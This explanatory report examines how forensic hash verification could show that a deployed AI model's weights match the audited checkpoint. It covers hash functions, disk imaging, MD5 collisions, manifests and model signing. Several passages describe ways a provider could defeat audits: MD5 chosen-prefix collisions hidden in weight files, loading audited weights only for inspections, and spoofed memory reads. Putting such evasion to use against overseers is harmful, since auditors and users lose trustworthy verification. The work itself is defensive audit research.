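# Forensic hash verification as a model for proving that deployed AI weights match audited ones

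## What it means for deployed weights to match audited ones

Digital forensics is the recovery and examination of data from computers and storage devices for use as evidence. An examiner who copies a suspect's disk has to show that the copy is identical to the original. Examiners usually do this by computing a short value, called a hash, from each and comparing the two, and by keeping a record of everyone who handled the disk. AI auditing has a similar problem. An outside auditor tests a model, often before release, and reports a finding. The company then runs a model under that name on its own machines, where the auditor can't observe it, and anyone who relies on the finding needs to know that the model answering users is the one the auditor tested. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out that conventional software security has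 largely solved this problem, since an audit of a device's firmware refers to the hash of a particular file. A hosted AI model is identified only by a public name, which the company can keep even when it changes the model.

### Two models that changed between test and release

On 20 December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs puzzle benchmarks for AI, published results for o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported a score of 75.7% on 100 semi-private tasks, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much compute. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, ARC Prize added a notice to the post saying that OpenAI had confirmed the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested.

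ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 was a different model from the December version. The released model accepted images as well as text, had less computing available per answer, and had extra training for chat and product use. OpenAI had trained the December version on part of the benchmark's public data but had not directly trained the released model on it. The released model scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop came from the model itself, because the computing budget changed at the same time.

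The other case comes from LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of two models. Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd*, advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick and attributed it to "an experimental chat version". Meta offered a different version for download. Within days, LMArena released a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The rank probably exaggerates the gap, since The Decoder also notes that scores on the leaderboard often differ only marginally. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that the rules did not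 forbid customised entries and that the entry's name contained "Experimental".

The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a provider that wants a score listed before release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. Arena removes the entry if the two differ. The rule relies on the provider's word, and the policy does not describe how Arena would detect a difference.

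### Weights, checkpoints, inference and audits

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic with them. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most advanced models that is reproduced in the legal archive AGORA, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Llama 4 Maverick has 400 billion weights, which take up 800 gigabytes at two bytes each.

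Training changes the weights step by step, and developers save them at intervals. Each saved set is a checkpoint, and the audited checkpoint is the one on which the evaluation ran. An audit may involve more than one checkpoint. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes to their models, examines the safety document that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic states that it evaluated the final released version, but some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. No single checkpoint corresponds to all the figures in such a document.

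Inference means using a trained model to produce answers. The program breaks a prompt into small pieces of text called tokens, runs them through the weights, picks a next token, and repeats until the response is complete. The weights stay fixed throughout. The company that runs inference for users is the provider, and the software and hardware it uses to do so are the inference stack.

"Audit" is the least precise of these terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims to give others assurance. It separates evaluation, which measures what a system does, from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true. Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks is evaluation, while checking that the deployed model is the tested one is verification.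 A company can do well on evaluation without offering any means of verification. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, September 2026) reports that there is no agreed standard yet for a rigorous audit, and auditors still disagree about whether they need the weights themselves.

### What a hash function does

A hash function takes a file of any length and computes from it a value of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line note or 800 gigabytes of weights. The same file always gives the same value. A file that differs by a single bit gives, with extremely high probability, a completely different one. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *Forensic Use of Hash Values and Associated Hash Algorithms* (2018) illustrates this with MD5, an older function that produces 128 bits:

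| Bit sequence | MD5 hash |
|---|---|
| 1000000000000000 | fc609b43cb8595a9a832cbc2591ed83a |
| 1000000000000001 | 9d26f82af6548210454c017a3179c0ec |
| 1000000010000000 | 688ec893e933aff724805d614e43f68e |

The lower two sequences each differ from the top one by a single digit, but the three hashes look unrelated. A hash comparison therefore cannot show that two models are nearly identical. It gives the same result, a mismatch, whether one bit among 400 billion weights was flipped or the whole model was retrained.

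Three security properties make such a function useful as evidence. Write H for the function and m for a file.

- Preimage resistance: given only a hash value h, nobody can feasibly find a file m with H(m) = h. A provider can therefore publish the hash of secret weights without giving the weights away.
- Second-preimage resistance: given a file m, nobody can feasibly find a different file m′ with H(m′) = H(m). This is what stops someone from swapping the file after an auditor has recorded its hash.
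- Collision resistance: nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both.

Collisions are the easiest of these to find, because each new file an attacker tries can match any of the earlier ones. Brute force against an ideal n-bit hash takes about 2ⁿ attempts for a preimage or second preimage, but only about 2^(n/2) for a collision. For SHA-256, even the 2¹²⁸ attempts needed for a collision are far out of reach. Researchers have published ways to create colliding files for two older functions, MD5 in 2004 and SHA-1 in 2017. In 2018, the Netherlands Forensic Institute still considered both usable for checking evidence. An examiner always starts from a given disk or hash, so an attacker would need a second preimage, and nobody had found an efficient way to make one.

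That reasoning does not carry over to AI audits, because the provider prepares the file it gives the auditor. If the hash function is broken, a dishonest provider could construct two files with the same hash, submit the harmless one and deploy the other. An audit therefore needs collision resistance too, which rules out MD5 and SHA-1.

None of the three properties has been mathematically proven; they are assumptions that hold until someone breaks the function. Accidental matches are not a concern, because the chance that an unrelated file shares a given SHA-256 value is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸. But a match shows only that the data has almost certainly not changed since someone computed the recorded value. If the auditor tested one file but hashed another, the hash will still match, even though the matching file is not the one tested.

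### From audited file to response

Between the audit and a user's screen, the weights pass through several forms:

1. The audited checkpoint sits in storage while evaluators run their tests on it.
2. The provider settles on a released file. It may have gone on training after the tests, or have chosen another variant, and it was here that o3 and Maverick parted from the versions people had tested.
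3. Engineers convert the released file into a serving copy. They often quantise it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. Meta's smaller Llama 4 Scout, for instance, fits on a single Nvidia H100 chip with four-bit weights.
4. Each server reads the serving copy into memory, often in pieces spread over several chips. A large service does this on many machines, and again after every restart.
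5. The inference stack combines the weights in memory with the user's prompt and much else to produce the response.

Any file can be hashed, including the audited checkpoint, the released file and the serving copy. Copying a file preserves its hash, but converting it changes the hash, even when the conversion is legitimate.

Abraham and Bucknall sort the changes a provider can make after release into three layers. The first is the model itself, which fine-tuning and quantisation alter. The second is the surrounding system, which includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), safety filters, document retrieval, and the rules that route requests to machines. The third is the surface that users interact with. For example, a company's chatbot and its programming interface may run different versions under one name. Current rules apply mostly to the model,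 although many of the changes happen outside it.

### Four things "the same model" can mean

Someone who says that a deployed model is the same as the audited one may be making any of four claims:

- The files are identical.
- The running servers loaded those files.
- Every user's request went to those servers.
- The service behaves as it did in the audit.

A file hash shows only whether files are identical. If an auditor recorded the hash of the audited checkpoint and someone later computes the same hash from the provider's released file, the two files are the same beyond reasonable dispute.

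Hashing a stored file does not prove which weights the servers loaded, because a provider can keep the audited file in storage, hash it whenever anyone asks, and run something else. Abraham and Bucknall write that one hosting company, Replicate, labels each deployed version with a hash of its content, and that an evaluator who noted the label can later verify that the served version is bit-identical. That seems too strong, because the label comes from Replicate and nobody outside the company computes a hash over what the server holds in memory. The label is still good evidence of which version Replicate intends to run, and no other company in their sample of nine model providers and seven hosts offered as much. Verifying what is in memory requires either an inspector with access to the machine or attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what software it started.

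The server that holds the audited weights may not be the one that answers a particular user, because providers vary what they serve by region, account and experiment. Ristea and Mavroudis studied system_fingerprint, a field that OpenAI returned with its responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Over two months in 2026, they sent one fixed prompt with fixed settings to six model names and collected 69,600 values. The steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o that customers treat as frozen, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common one accounted for only 18.8% of responses. This shows that a fixed name is a poor guide to where a request goes, but it doesn't prove that the weights changed, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the field reflects.

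Behaviour can change while every weight stays the same. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service lacks, so one GPT-5 model can answer differently in the two places. The reverse also happens: a carefully quantised copy may pass every test that the original passed, although its hash matches nothing on record. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, put the behavioural claim into a formula, as part of a broader condition that also covers honest billing. Let M\*(x) be the distribution of responses that the agreed model would give to a prompt x, S(x) the distribution that the service actually gives, and D an agreed measure of the distance between them. The service is faithful if

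D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε

for every prompt x in the workload, where ε leaves room for harmless numerical differences between machines. Everything then depends on the size of ε, and hashing is no help in choosing it. Nor can anyone read the answer off a benchmark score. In a reply to critics of its leaderboard, Arena discussed a single checkpoint that had received scores of 1069 and 1054 on two submissions, a difference well within the margins of error.

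Any change to a model's weights makes a hash comparison fail, but researchers also disagree about how much a model may change and still count as the same. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines a model's identity by its family and size, so a quantised copy counts as the same model. Abraham and Bucknall count quantisation as a change to the model. *CertClaim* (2026), a method for checking coding services, includes the list of permitted deployments in the provider's claim and tests whether any of them explains the evidence. The Californian law requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model and leaves large developers to describe how they decide what is substantial.

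### Honest mistakes and deliberate substitution

A mismatch often involves no deceit. An engineer deploys last month's checkpoint, a transfer corrupts a file, or a team updates the model and forgets to tell the auditor. If the provider compares hashes before loading the weights, it will catch the wrong checkpoint and the corrupted file with very little work. But this comparison can't protect against a provider that substitutes a model on purpose, because the provider runs the check and reports the result.

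Providers have a motive to substitute smaller or more heavily quantised models, which are cheaper to run. It is hard to know how often they do so deliberately. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 audit of 31 endpoints, the addresses at which commercial providers offered Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the responses followed a different distribution from those of Meta's published weights, but a test of outputs cannot distinguish a cost-cutting swap from a careless configuration.

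The available methods differ in whether they catch deliberate changes as well as unintended ones. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that probing a service from outside will eventually reveal most unintended changes, but a provider that recognises the probes can tune its replacement model to pass them. Attestation would also expose a deliberate change, provided the provider set up the hardware honestly and does not control the whole attestation system. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues assessed, every cryptographic or hardware mechanism needs the provider to install it, so the provider has to agree to be checked. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on a four-level scale by how little they take on trust, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the top level. In January 2026, they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible.

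*CertClaim* reports that existing methods either flag honest providers after permitted changes or miss models derived from the claimed one. It sets two requirements for a sound test. Under every permitted deployment, the probability of falsely accusing an honest provider should be at most α, a limit fixed in advance. The test should also reject a sufficiently different substitute with high probability. A comparison against the audited checkpoint's hash alone would flag every provider that quantised its model with the auditor's permission. To avoid that, someone has to hash the converted file as well and vouch for the conversion.

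## How forensic examiners make and check a bit-exact copy

Comparing two hashes is the easy part of making a forensic copy. Most of the procedure is meant to keep the original from changing while the examiner reads it and to ensure that the copying tool reads all of it. Anyone who wants to use hash comparison for AI models has to ask how much of the rest of the procedure can also be applied to them.

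### Imaging a seized disk

A forensic image is a bit-for-bit copy of a storage device, including the deleted and unused areas that an ordinary file copy leaves out. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisitions*, which the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence revised in 2023, gives one guiding principle: change the source as little as possible. For a seized hard disk, the steps are roughly these:

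1. The examiner notes the disk's make, model and serial number, and connects it to a computer through a write blocker. This device lets read commands through and suppresses any command that might change the disk.
2. The imaging tool reads the disk from beginning to end and computes a hash of what it reads.
3. The tool writes the same stream of bits to an image file on separate, trusted storage. One pass over the disk can serve for both hashing and copying.
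4. The tool reads the finished image back and hashes it.
5. The examiner compares the two hashes, checks the tool's log for read errors, and enters the results in the case record.
6. The examiner puts the image into storage and makes a working copy for the analysis.
7. Anyone who later receives the image hashes it again and compares the result with the recorded value.

Police send the Netherlands Forensic Institute a copy of a suspect's disk together with the hashes they computed, and an examiner recomputes the hashes on arrival. When the institute returns its findings, it reports a hash for each file. If there are many files, it puts all the hashes into one text file and reports the hash of that file. An auditor can use the same method for a large model, which also consists of many files.

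Examiners need the write blocker because attaching a disk to a computer can alter it. *Digital Investigation Techniques* (Lyle, Guttman and colleagues, 2022), a review of the field's scientific basis for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an operating system that changes files' access times by opening them as it starts up. Telling the computer to treat the disk as read-only may not prevent changes. According to *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media*, a course page from Portland State University, several Linux file systems will complete interrupted writes on a disk even in read-only mode, unless the examiner turns this off separately.

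The image can be raw or in a forensic container. A raw image contains only the uncompressed bits, so the examiner has to store the hash and case details separately. A container can store them with the data and can also compress the data. Lyle and colleagues count more than 30 container formats, of which e01 is the most common. Examiners compare hashes of the disk's contents rather than of the container files, because two containers can hold the same disk and still differ as files, for instance if one examiner chose stronger compression. Weight files raise the same problem, since files in different formats can store identical numbers.

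Matching hashes do not show that the tool read the whole disk. Some drives have an area hidden from the operating system, either for the manufacturer's recovery software or because someone wanted to hide data there. The Portland State page shows a drive that reports 586,070,255 sectors (the small fixed-size units in which a disk stores data) but has 586,072,368. A tool that uses the reported size will miss 2,113 sectors, and the hashes will still match because both are computed from the same incomplete data.

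### How NIST tests the tools

NIST has tested forensic tools since 2002. No published standards defined what an imaging tool should do, so its testers wrote their own specifications and derived test cases from them. For disk imaging, they fill every sector of a test drive with unique content that includes the sector's address. They then run the tool and use the addresses in the image to identify any sector that is missing, repeated or in the wrong place.

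By 2022 NIST had tested over 250 tools, and most had only minor anomalies. One version of the imaging program EnCase, for example, recorded seven sectors incorrectly, in a region that holds no user data. The worst failure was in 2003, when the program SafeBack, in one configuration, copied only 2,097,270 of a disk's 17,921,835 sectors (about 12%) but reported success. The vendor fixed the fault within two days of hearing about it.

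Lyle and colleagues argue that an error rate is usually the wrong way to describe such tools, because their errors are systematic. A faulty program gives wrong results whenever some obscure condition arises and correct results otherwise. A good hash function has a false-match rate of practically zero, but a program that implements it badly may fail on almost every file in some collections. The same would hold for a tool that hashes AI weights. If it read only the first of several weight files, it would miss any change in the others, however often the check was repeated. NIST's approach would carry over well to such a tool. A tester could change one block at a time in a dummy checkpoint and see whether the hash changes.

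### The dispute over MD5 and SHA-1

Two different files can share a hash by accident or because someone constructed them to. The table gives the Netherlands Forensic Institute's figures for the chance that an unrelated file matches a given one. It also gives the work needed to construct two files with different beginnings but the same hash. For MD5 and SHA-1, this work is measured in hash computations, and the figures come from Stevens's *A Survey of Chosen-Prefix Collision Attacks*.

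| Function | Chance of an accidental match | Cost of a deliberate collision |
|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 2⁻¹²⁸ ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻³⁹ | 2³⁹ |
| SHA-1 | 2⁻¹⁶⁰ ≈ 6.8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | about 2⁶³ |
| SHA-256 | 2⁻²⁵⁶ ≈ 8.6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ | about 2¹²⁸ (brute force) |

Accidental collisions are too rare to matter for any of the three hash functions. Mead (2006) searched NIST's reference library of known software for different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 value and found none. This is expected, because even among 50 million files, the chance that any two share an MD5 value by accident is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴.

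MD5 collisions are easy to create deliberately. The Register's *Crypto collision used to hijack Windows Update goes mainstream* (2014) describes how the security researcher Nat McHugh took photographs of James Brown and Barry White from the web and added computed data to the end of each so that both had the same MD5 hash. The work took a few hours on a rented computer and cost less than a dollar.

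Forensic bodies nevertheless accept MD5 and SHA-1 for checking that evidence has not changed. SWGDE's 2019 *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms* does so while urging everyone to move to SHA-2 (the family that includes SHA-256) or SHA-3. Like the Netherlands Forensic Institute, SWGDE reasons that a forger would need a second preimage because the examiner records the hash first. It concludes that anyone who wants to manipulate the evidence undetected has to do it before the examiner takes the hash. Lyle and colleagues likewise call the collision attacks irrelevant to forensics.

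Cryptographers tend to dislike this conclusion even when they accept the reasoning. In *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018*, Schneier (2018) called a draft of the SWGDE position "technically correct" but thought it bad form to accept the two functions for any purpose. Habit seems to explain much of their continued use. The developer of a tool for looking up known files commented under Schneier's post that more than 99.9% of queries had used MD5, so the tool no longer supported anything else.

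*MD5 should not be used in forensics (or anywhere else)* (2018), a blog post by a forensic examiner who had followed Marc Stevens's public comments on the question, raises a more serious objection. Stevens argued that people who defend MD5 in forensics are relying on other safeguards, such as the chain of custody, to make the evidence trustworthy. This seems right. Any simple checksum will catch an accidental change, and keeping the disk in a locked room and the hash in a signed record is mostly what prevents a deliberate one. An auditor of a hosted model has much less of this protection because the provider keeps the files, so the auditor has to rely more on the hash.

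Some examiners record both an MD5 and a SHA-1 value, on the theory that nobody can forge both at once. Forging both is harder than a contributor to the mailing-list thread *The computer forensics world still using SHA-1* claimed. The contributor argued that it would be easy because both functions process data block by block, so an attacker could break each in different blocks. But the blocks that make the SHA-1 values match would normally break the MD5 match. Even so, examiners have little reason to depend on the combination when SHA-256 is freely available.

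### A colliding file on a disk

Kessler (2016), in *The Impact of MD5 File Hash Collisions On Digital Forensic Imaging*, tested whether a file with the same MD5 hash as another could replace it without changing the hash of the whole disk. Kessler imagined a trial in which the prosecution presents incriminating photographs with their MD5 hashes, and the defence produces holiday photographs with the same hashes. The jury might then wonder whether an investigator had planted the incriminating ones.

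Kessler put seven files on a 32-megabyte USB stick. One was a 128-byte file from a published pair that differ in six bits but have the same MD5 hash. Kessler imaged the stick, overwrote that file with the other file from the pair in the same location, and imaged the stick again. Nothing else on the stick had changed, but the two images had different MD5 hashes. Restoring the original file brought back the original hash. Kessler concluded that the courtroom scenario could not happen.

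The measurement is sound, but the conclusion is too strong. MD5 works through data in blocks of 64 bytes and carries a running value from each block to the next. Whoever makes a colliding pair makes it for one particular running value, which means for one particular stretch of data in front of it. The published pair collides when nothing precedes it. On Kessler's stick, 24,905 bytes of other data came first, so the running value was different and the pair no longer collided. (The pair did not even line up with the 64-byte blocks, since 24,905 is not a multiple of 64.)

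Stevens gives the general form of such a collision. Write ‖ for joining data end to end. For any shared beginning P whose length is a multiple of 64 bytes, an attacker can compute two different 128-byte strings C₁ and C₂ such that

H(P ‖ C₁ ‖ S) = H(P ‖ C₂ ‖ S)

for every shared ending S. Now let P be everything on the disk before the colliding bytes and S everything after them. The two disks differ, and their images have the same MD5 hash. Finding C₁ and C₂ takes about 2¹⁶ hash computations, which is trivial for a laptop. Kessler's experiment did not try this. The attacker would need control of the disk before the police seized it, and the two versions of the file would almost certainly have different hashes when hashed separately, because the strings collide only behind P. Kessler's practical advice, to hash both the individual files and the whole image, therefore still stands.

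### When the provider makes both files

In an AI audit, the provider makes both the submitted model and the deployed one, so neither file is fixed in advance. Forensic examiners face a similar problem when they save time by skipping files whose hashes appear on a list of known harmless software. Another comment under Schneier's post describes how an attacker could abuse such a list by writing a harmless game and a piece of malware with the same MD5 hash, getting the game onto the list, and then using the malware. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's remedy is to list files as harmless only if they come from a known and trusted source. An AI auditor can't do the same, because the files come from the company being audited.

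With MD5, a dishonest provider could proceed as follows. Let P₁ be the weights of a well-behaved model and P₂ the weights of a cheaper or less safe one, padded to the same length. A chosen-prefix attack, which is the kind that McHugh used on the photographs, finds short strings C₁ and C₂ such that

H(P₁ ‖ C₁) = H(P₂ ‖ C₂).

The provider submits the first file and deploys the second, and every later comparison succeeds. Stevens notes that attackers usually struggle to hide the random-looking strings in a structured document. Hiding them in a weight file should be easy, because a few thousand unused bytes would hardly stand out among hundreds of gigabytes of numbers.

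A commitment is a published value that is supposed to bind its maker to particular data. *Chosen-prefix collisions*, a page on Stevens's website, explains how to make one MD5 hash serve as a commitment to any of three prepared messages. In November 2007 the researchers used this technique to "predict" the result of the 2008 US presidential election. A provider that publishes the MD5 hash of secret weights could be using the same technique. *Chosen-Prefix Collisions for MD5 and Applications* adds that collision strings at the end of a program can defeat the hash checks that people run on downloaded software. An auditor would run a similar check on a downloaded checkpoint.

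Attacking SHA-1 this way takes about twenty million times more computation, but that offers little protection here, because the researchers who managed it used graphics processors, which large AI providers own in enormous numbers. An auditor should use SHA-256 or SHA-3, because SWGDE knew of no successful attack on either in 2019.

This advice could change. In a joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms. They recommended a faster move to post-quantum standards, which mainly replace public-key encryption and signatures, so they probably did not mean hash functions. As a precaution, an auditor could record a SHA-3 value next to the SHA-256 one, because SHA-3 does not use the block-chaining design that SHA-256 shares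 with MD5 and SHA-1.

The auditor can also guard against a colliding pair that the provider prepared in advance. After receiving the file, the auditor picks a random string and hashes the string followed by the file. The prepared pair should then no longer collide, for the same reason that Kessler's pair did not. The auditor records the string with the hash, and anyone who later checks the served file puts the same string in front of it before hashing. The provider could still look for a new file that matches, but by then the audited file is fixed, as it is in forensics.

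### Sources that change during copying

A spinning hard disk is close to ideal for hashing because it keeps its data unchanged when the power is off. Other sources are less suitable, and even hard disks wear out. When a tool meets a sector it can't read, it may retry, skip it or fill the gap with padding. Lyle and colleagues found that tools often also omit readable sectors next to a bad one. Two competent examiners can therefore image the same damaged disk and get different hashes.

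Solid-state drives, which store data in chips, erase some of it on their own. When a user deletes a file, the operating system can send a command called TRIM to mark the space as free, and the drive's internal controller clears it later. A write blocker cannot prevent this, because it only stops commands from the computer, and the controller resumes clearing the space as soon as the drive has power. *Forensic Imaging of Storage Media* reports research finding that at most about 27% of deleted blocks survive when TRIM is on, whereas nearly all survive when it is off. Files that the user has not deleted are generally safe, but the hash of the whole drive may change between readings without any tampering.

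Examiners usually cannot use a write blocker on a phone. The phone has to be running for most kinds of extraction, its data may change at any time, and some methods require the examiner to load a program onto it, which overwrites whatever was stored in that space. An examiner who extracts the same phone twice should not expect the hashes to match.

Copying the memory of a running computer is harder still. The system keeps changing its memory while the tool reads it, and examiners call the resulting inconsistency smear. For example, the tool might copy a program's index in the first minute of a ten-minute copy, and by the ninth minute the program has moved the indexed data. The image then contains an index that points to the wrong places, and it may not match any state the machine was ever in. The examiner can still hash the image to detect any later change, but nobody can check it against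 the original, because the original no longer exists in that form.

When examiners cannot avoid changing the source, they make a weaker claim and support it with records. SWGDE asks them to document the process in enough detail to account for the traces it left, and to keep it "auditable and repeatable" where possible. On a running machine, they generally copy the most short-lived data first. They run their own trusted programs from media they control, with the lowest privileges they need, and log everything they do. The record may also include the tool and its version, the date and time, and any errors. A second attempt on a phone or a running computer is unlikely to yield the same bits, so "repeatable" has to mean that another examiner could follow the same steps and understand why the results differ.

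### A serving cluster as a disk and as a running machine

Whether the forensic practice transfers to a deployed model depends on which part of the deployment the auditor wants to check.

For hashing, the serving copy in storage is like a seized disk, and in some ways better. It is an ordinary file that nobody needs to modify, and neither reading it nor a solid-state drive's housekeeping changes its contents. An auditor can hash it on any day and should get the same value. At 500 megabytes a second, a speed that the Portland State page uses for its estimates, reading the 800 gigabytes of Llama 4 Maverick would take about 27 minutes.

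An auditor who does this is making what SWGDE calls a targeted collection, a copy of selected files. Unlike an image of the whole disk, a targeted collection doesn't show what else is on the disk. If a provider keeps a second set of weights in another folder, hashing the audited file will not reveal it.

Much of the memory in a server running an AI model changes constantly as requests come and go, so a full copy would mix data from different moments. The weights stay fixed while the model answers, though, so an inspector who could read only the regions that hold them should get the same bytes twice. That makes the task easier than copying the memory of an ordinary computer.

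Those bytes are difficult to relate to the file because a large model is spread over several chips, often in a different arrangement from the one on disk. Examiners face a similar problem with RAID arrays, which distribute a single volume over several disks. They cannot compare the hash of one disk with the hash of the volume, and to rebuild the volume they need to know the order of the disks, the size of the pieces and several other settings. An auditor would similarly need to know how the model's weights are arranged across the chips, and would have to get this information from the provider or work it out independently.

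A whole cluster is much more like a running machine. Providers replace models server by server, so an inspector who checks the servers in turn may collect a mixture of old and new hashes, which is smear on a larger scale. A dishonest provider could exploit this by loading the audited weights onto each server shortly before the inspector arrives and removing them afterwards.

The biggest difference is that police take the disk away from the suspect, while a serving cluster stays under the provider's control and has to keep working during the inspection. Examiners can bring trusted programs on their own media in case the machine's installed tools are unreliable, but those programs still have to read memory through the provider's operating system. The provider could make that system return the bytes of the audited file while the chips compute with something else. The tool would correctly hash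 the data it received, and the hash would match. SWGDE warns that its practices may not apply to complex live acquisitions, and copying memory from a cluster that the party under investigation still operates would be a very complex one.

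## Recording the hash of an audited checkpoint

To compare hashes later, an auditor has to decide during the audit which data to hash. A forensic examiner hashes every sector of a seized disk, but a model is a folder of files, some of which affect its answers without containing weights.

### The files that make up a model

The largest files in the folder hold the weights. A configuration file lists the number of layers, their sizes and other settings the program needs for the arithmetic. For models made up of many subnetworks, called experts, it also sets how many experts process each token. The tokenizer divides text into tokens and gives each one a number. With a different tokenizer, the same weights would receive different numbers for the same prompt. The chat template is a short script that joins the system prompt and the messages into one text and marks who wrote each part. Someone who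 edits the template could add a hidden instruction to every conversation without changing the weights.

The auditor has to hash all of these. In Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a user signs the whole folder of a small IBM model and then deletes the configuration file. Verification fails even though every weight is still in place.

Hashing each file separately is not enough because someone could combine genuine files from different versions, as Red Hat points out. The usual solution is a manifest, a single list of every file and its hash. The auditor can then hash the manifest, as the Netherlands Forensic Institute does with its text file of hashes, and refer to the whole model by that one value.

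Some files should stay out of the manifest. A downloaded folder often contains version-control data and a readme, and correcting a typo in the readme would change the overall hash. If the manifest does include the readme, anyone who compares the two manifests can at least see that only the readme differs.

### Identical weights with different hashes

Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, recommends splitting weights into files of about 20 gigabytes and does not accept files above 50, according to Red Hat. Llama 4 Maverick's 800 gigabytes would fill 40 files at the recommended size and 16 at the maximum. Both sets would hold the same weights, but none of their file hashes would match. Joining each set end to end before hashing would still produce different hashes, because in common formats each file begins with its own header.

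Saving the weights in another format changes the bytes again. Even within one format, an edit to the descriptive data is enough to change the hash. The documentation of *llama-gguf-hash*, a tool for a format called GGUF, gives this as the reason for hashing each tensor separately. A tensor is one block of weights, such as a single matrix in one layer. An auditor could combine the tensor hashes into a value for the whole model, writing ‖ again for joining data end to end:

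hᵢ = H(nameᵢ ‖ typeᵢ ‖ shapeᵢ ‖ dataᵢ)

R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ), with the tensors sorted by name.

If the auditor hashes the tensors in sorted order, along with their shapes, it makes no difference how the provider divides the weights into files. The hash has to include the shapes because a matrix with two rows and three columns can have exactly the same bytes as one with three rows and two columns. The tensors have to be sorted because two programs may list them in different orders. Ecosyste.ms' *GGUF Tools* describes a script called gguf-checksum that sorts a file's fields for this reason. The script's documentation warns that its result will not match that of an ordinary SHA-256 program, so the auditor's record has to name the tool and its settings as well as the hash.

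By default, *llama-gguf-hash* computes a fast 64-bit checksum that gives no real protection against forgery, so an auditor would have to select SHA-256. The manual page, Debian's *llama-gguf-hash* (2026), also lists an option for checking a model against a saved manifest.

Tensor hashes cover only the tensors in a file. Google warns that an attacker can exploit some file formats to hide code that runs when someone loads the model. Such code would change the file's hash but none of the tensor hashes, so recording both makes sense. Neither kind of hash will match the recorded value after the model is quantised.

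### The OpenSSF model signing format

A manifest is useful only if people know who made it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has adapted the digital signatures that developers put on software to AI models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. With the reference tool, signing works roughly like this:

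1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder. It can also hash a very large file in pieces, so that several processors share the work.
2. It writes a manifest that pairs each file's path with its hash, always in the same standard form.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can make one.
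4. If the developer uses Sigstore, a public signing service, Sigstore enters the signature in a transparency log. This is a public list to which entries can be added but from which nobody can remove them.
5. The tool saves the manifest, the signature and the material for checking them in one separate file, and leaves the model's own files as they were.

A user who downloads the model runs the same tool, which checks the signature, recomputes the hash of every file on disk and compares each hash with the one in the manifest. It reports success only if all of them match. The user has to specify whose signature to expect, because anyone can sign a tampered model in their own name.

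With Sigstore, developers don't have to guard a private key for years. The developer logs in with an existing account, for example at GitHub or Google, and receives a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that a rogue insider can't secretly release a model under the company's signature, because the signature would appear in the log. This works only if the company watches the log, which the documentation, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), tells signers to do. A developer could still sign two different models and log both, and users would find out only if someone compared the entries, so Google overstates the protection when it writes that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model.

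As of version 1.1.1, the tool hashed whole files and pieces of files, but not tensors. Splitting a model differently or saving it in another format therefore requires a new signature.

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has tried the format on Kaggle, its site for sharing models and datasets. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle automatically signs each model during upload, using the identity of the uploader's account.

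### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key or account signed a list of hashes, and that the files on disk still match the list. NVIDIA's article shows a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 in the catalogue. Users check that signature against NVIDIA's certificate, so it shows that NVIDIA published those files. Someone would have to compare the files with Meta's hashes to learn whether they match Meta's release.

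The signature also proves nothing about what happened to the files before signing. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises developers to sign as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) mentions an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the company's internal models. NVIDIA signs just before publishing, which protects the download but not the earlier steps.

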